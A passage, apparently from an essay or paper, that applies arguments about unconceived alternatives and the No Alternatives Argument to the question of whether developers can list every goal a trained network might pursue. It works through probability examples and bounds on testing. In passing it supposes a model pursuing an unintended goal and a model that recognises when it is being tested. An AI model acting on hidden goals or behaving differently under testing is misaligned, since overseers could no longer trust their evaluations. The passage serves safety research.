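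John Stuart Mill had a similar worry in the nineteenth century. He thought there were probably a thousand other possible hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" because nothing in our experience resembles them. Most philosophers of science are less worried. Philip Kitcher replies that we should wait until somebody produces a rival and then consider whether it is serious. Waiting seems reasonable for many scientific theories, which remain useful even after better ones replace them. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, for example. But if developers don't think of a goal until a model acts on it, the model may already have done damage.

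Dellsén replies in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the likelihood of missing alternatives depends on how scientists organise their research and how long a theory has been around. By this standard, lists of network goals deserve little trust so far, because few groups have worked on them, and not for long. A new training method may also make new goals possible, so years spent searching for the goals of older models may be weaker evidence that a newer model's list is complete.

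Stanford's historical evidence doesn't transfer easily to networks, because there is no long history of accepted theories about their goals being replaced by later ones. He also directs his argument at theories about remote parts of nature, and accepts that elimination often works in everyday life. A mechanic who knows every part of a car can list what might stop it from starting. Developers have some of the same advantages, since they can copy a network, repeat its training with different data and inspect its internal activity. This may be enough to list the goals worth considering for the agent in CoinRun. Making such a list for a large language model is harder, because nobody has a full list of its concepts and some may have no human equivalent, as Mill feared.

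### When failing to find a rival is evidence

If many people search hard for rivals to a hypothesis and find none, perhaps there are few to find. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that under certain conditions, failing to find rivals makes a hypothesis more likely to be correct. They call a hypothesis correct if it agrees with all past and future observations, even if it isn't the true explanation. They count two rivals as different only if their predictions differ, and they don't count a small adjustment to a hypothesis as a new one.

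They assume that:

- once we know how many rivals there are, failing to find one gives no further information about whether the hypothesis is correct;
- the difficulty of the search is independent of the number of rivals;
- failure doesn't become more likely as the number of rivals grows, or less likely as the search gets harder;
- the hypothesis doesn't become more likely to be correct as the number of rivals grows.

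Finally, we must be unsure how many rivals there are. For at least two of the numbers we consider possible, failure and a correct hypothesis must both be more likely under the smaller number than under the larger. The proof compares the possible numbers two at a time. Neither failure nor a correct hypothesis is ever less likely under the smaller number, and in at least one pair both are more likely, so learning of the failure raises the probability that the hypothesis is correct.

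For example, suppose there are either no rival goals that fit the evidence or ten, with equal probability. If there are ten, they and the intended goal are all equally likely. Across both cases, the intended goal has an initial probability of about 55%. A team searches for rivals, and if there are ten, it has an 80% chance of finding at least one. If it finds none, the probability that none exist rises from 50% to 83%, and the probability of the intended goal rises to 85%.

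Dawid and colleagues point out that the search may also fail because the problem is too hard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the team couldn't find a rival goal even if there were ten. Its failure then raises the probability of the intended goal only from 55% to 66%, while the probability that the search was too hard rises from 50% to 62.5%, a slightly larger proportional increase. Without some other reason to trust the searchers, their failure is as much evidence about their ability as about the goals.

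Philosophers also dispute how much the theorem achieves. Van Basshuysen argues in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument* that the proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already accept that something other than empirical evidence can confirm a theory. This is less of a problem for networks, since developers can run tests as well as search for rivals. Tushar Menon objects that the confirmation is significant only if we choose implausible prior probabilities for the number of rivals. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that suitable priors are plausible in a successful research field.

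That reply is hard to use here, because nobody has a record of correctly predicting the goals of advanced networks. The argument's main premise also fails, since researchers have found many rivals to the intended goal. Researchers could still apply the argument to the claim that their list is complete if long searches by independent groups stopped finding new kinds of goal. The existing lists differ, which suggests that this hasn't happened yet.

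Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the priors on the past success of similar theories. Researchers could build a record of past success with small networks. Several teams would list every goal they thought a network might learn, and others would then train many such networks and find out which goals the networks pursued. If the lists missed the actual goal in 10% of cases, 10% would be a sensible starting point for the catch-all in similar networks. Applying that figure to a much larger model would be risky, especially if the model could recognise the tests.

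### What a bound adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the problem of unconceived alternatives to drawing a curve through points on a graph. Each new point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many that still fit. In a trained network, however, the parameter ceiling sets a limit of the kind Keynes could only assume for nature, so the number of possible goals for a fixed prompt is finite, including goals nobody has thought of.

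The theorem of Dawid and colleagues requires only some chance that the number of rivals is finite, and the parameter ceiling makes this certain. Dawid and colleagues also show that someone can be almost sure there are only a few rivals and still have an infinite expected number of them. The ceiling rules this out too, but the expected number can still be enormous. If there were a 1% chance that the number of rivals was close to the ceiling, the expected number would be about 128 billion bits long, only 7 bits shorter than the ceiling.

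We also can't tell from a finite bound how probable the unlisted goals are. If a team lists a million of the 2^50 one-concept goals, more than 99.9999% are missing from the list. The catch-all would have nearly all the probability if every goal were equally likely, but it might have almost none if training strongly favours a few obvious goals and the team has listed those.

The bound is more useful when we test a whole class of goals at once, because then nobody has to name each goal. For a class of 2^50 goals, the finite-class formula requires about 4,160 random tests, which would cover the goals nobody has thought of as well as the listed ones.

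The tests would still leave goals that rarely or never cause bad behaviour in the situations sampled. Suppose that, of the catch-all's 10%, six percentage points belong to goals that fail the tests and four to goals that pass. Once the listed rivals are ruled out, the intended goal has a probability of about 94%. If instead one point belongs to goals that fail and nine to goals that pass, the probability is 87%. The number of goals in the catch-all doesn't determine this split.

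A tighter bound can also bring back the catch-all. Limiting the class to one-concept goals makes it small enough for the formula to be useful, but the network's goal might involve several concepts or a long list of exceptions. We would then have to assign a probability to "the goal isn't in the class" and defend it like any other catch-all. The parameter ceiling covers everything the network could compute, but under the same formula it requires about 9 trillion tests.
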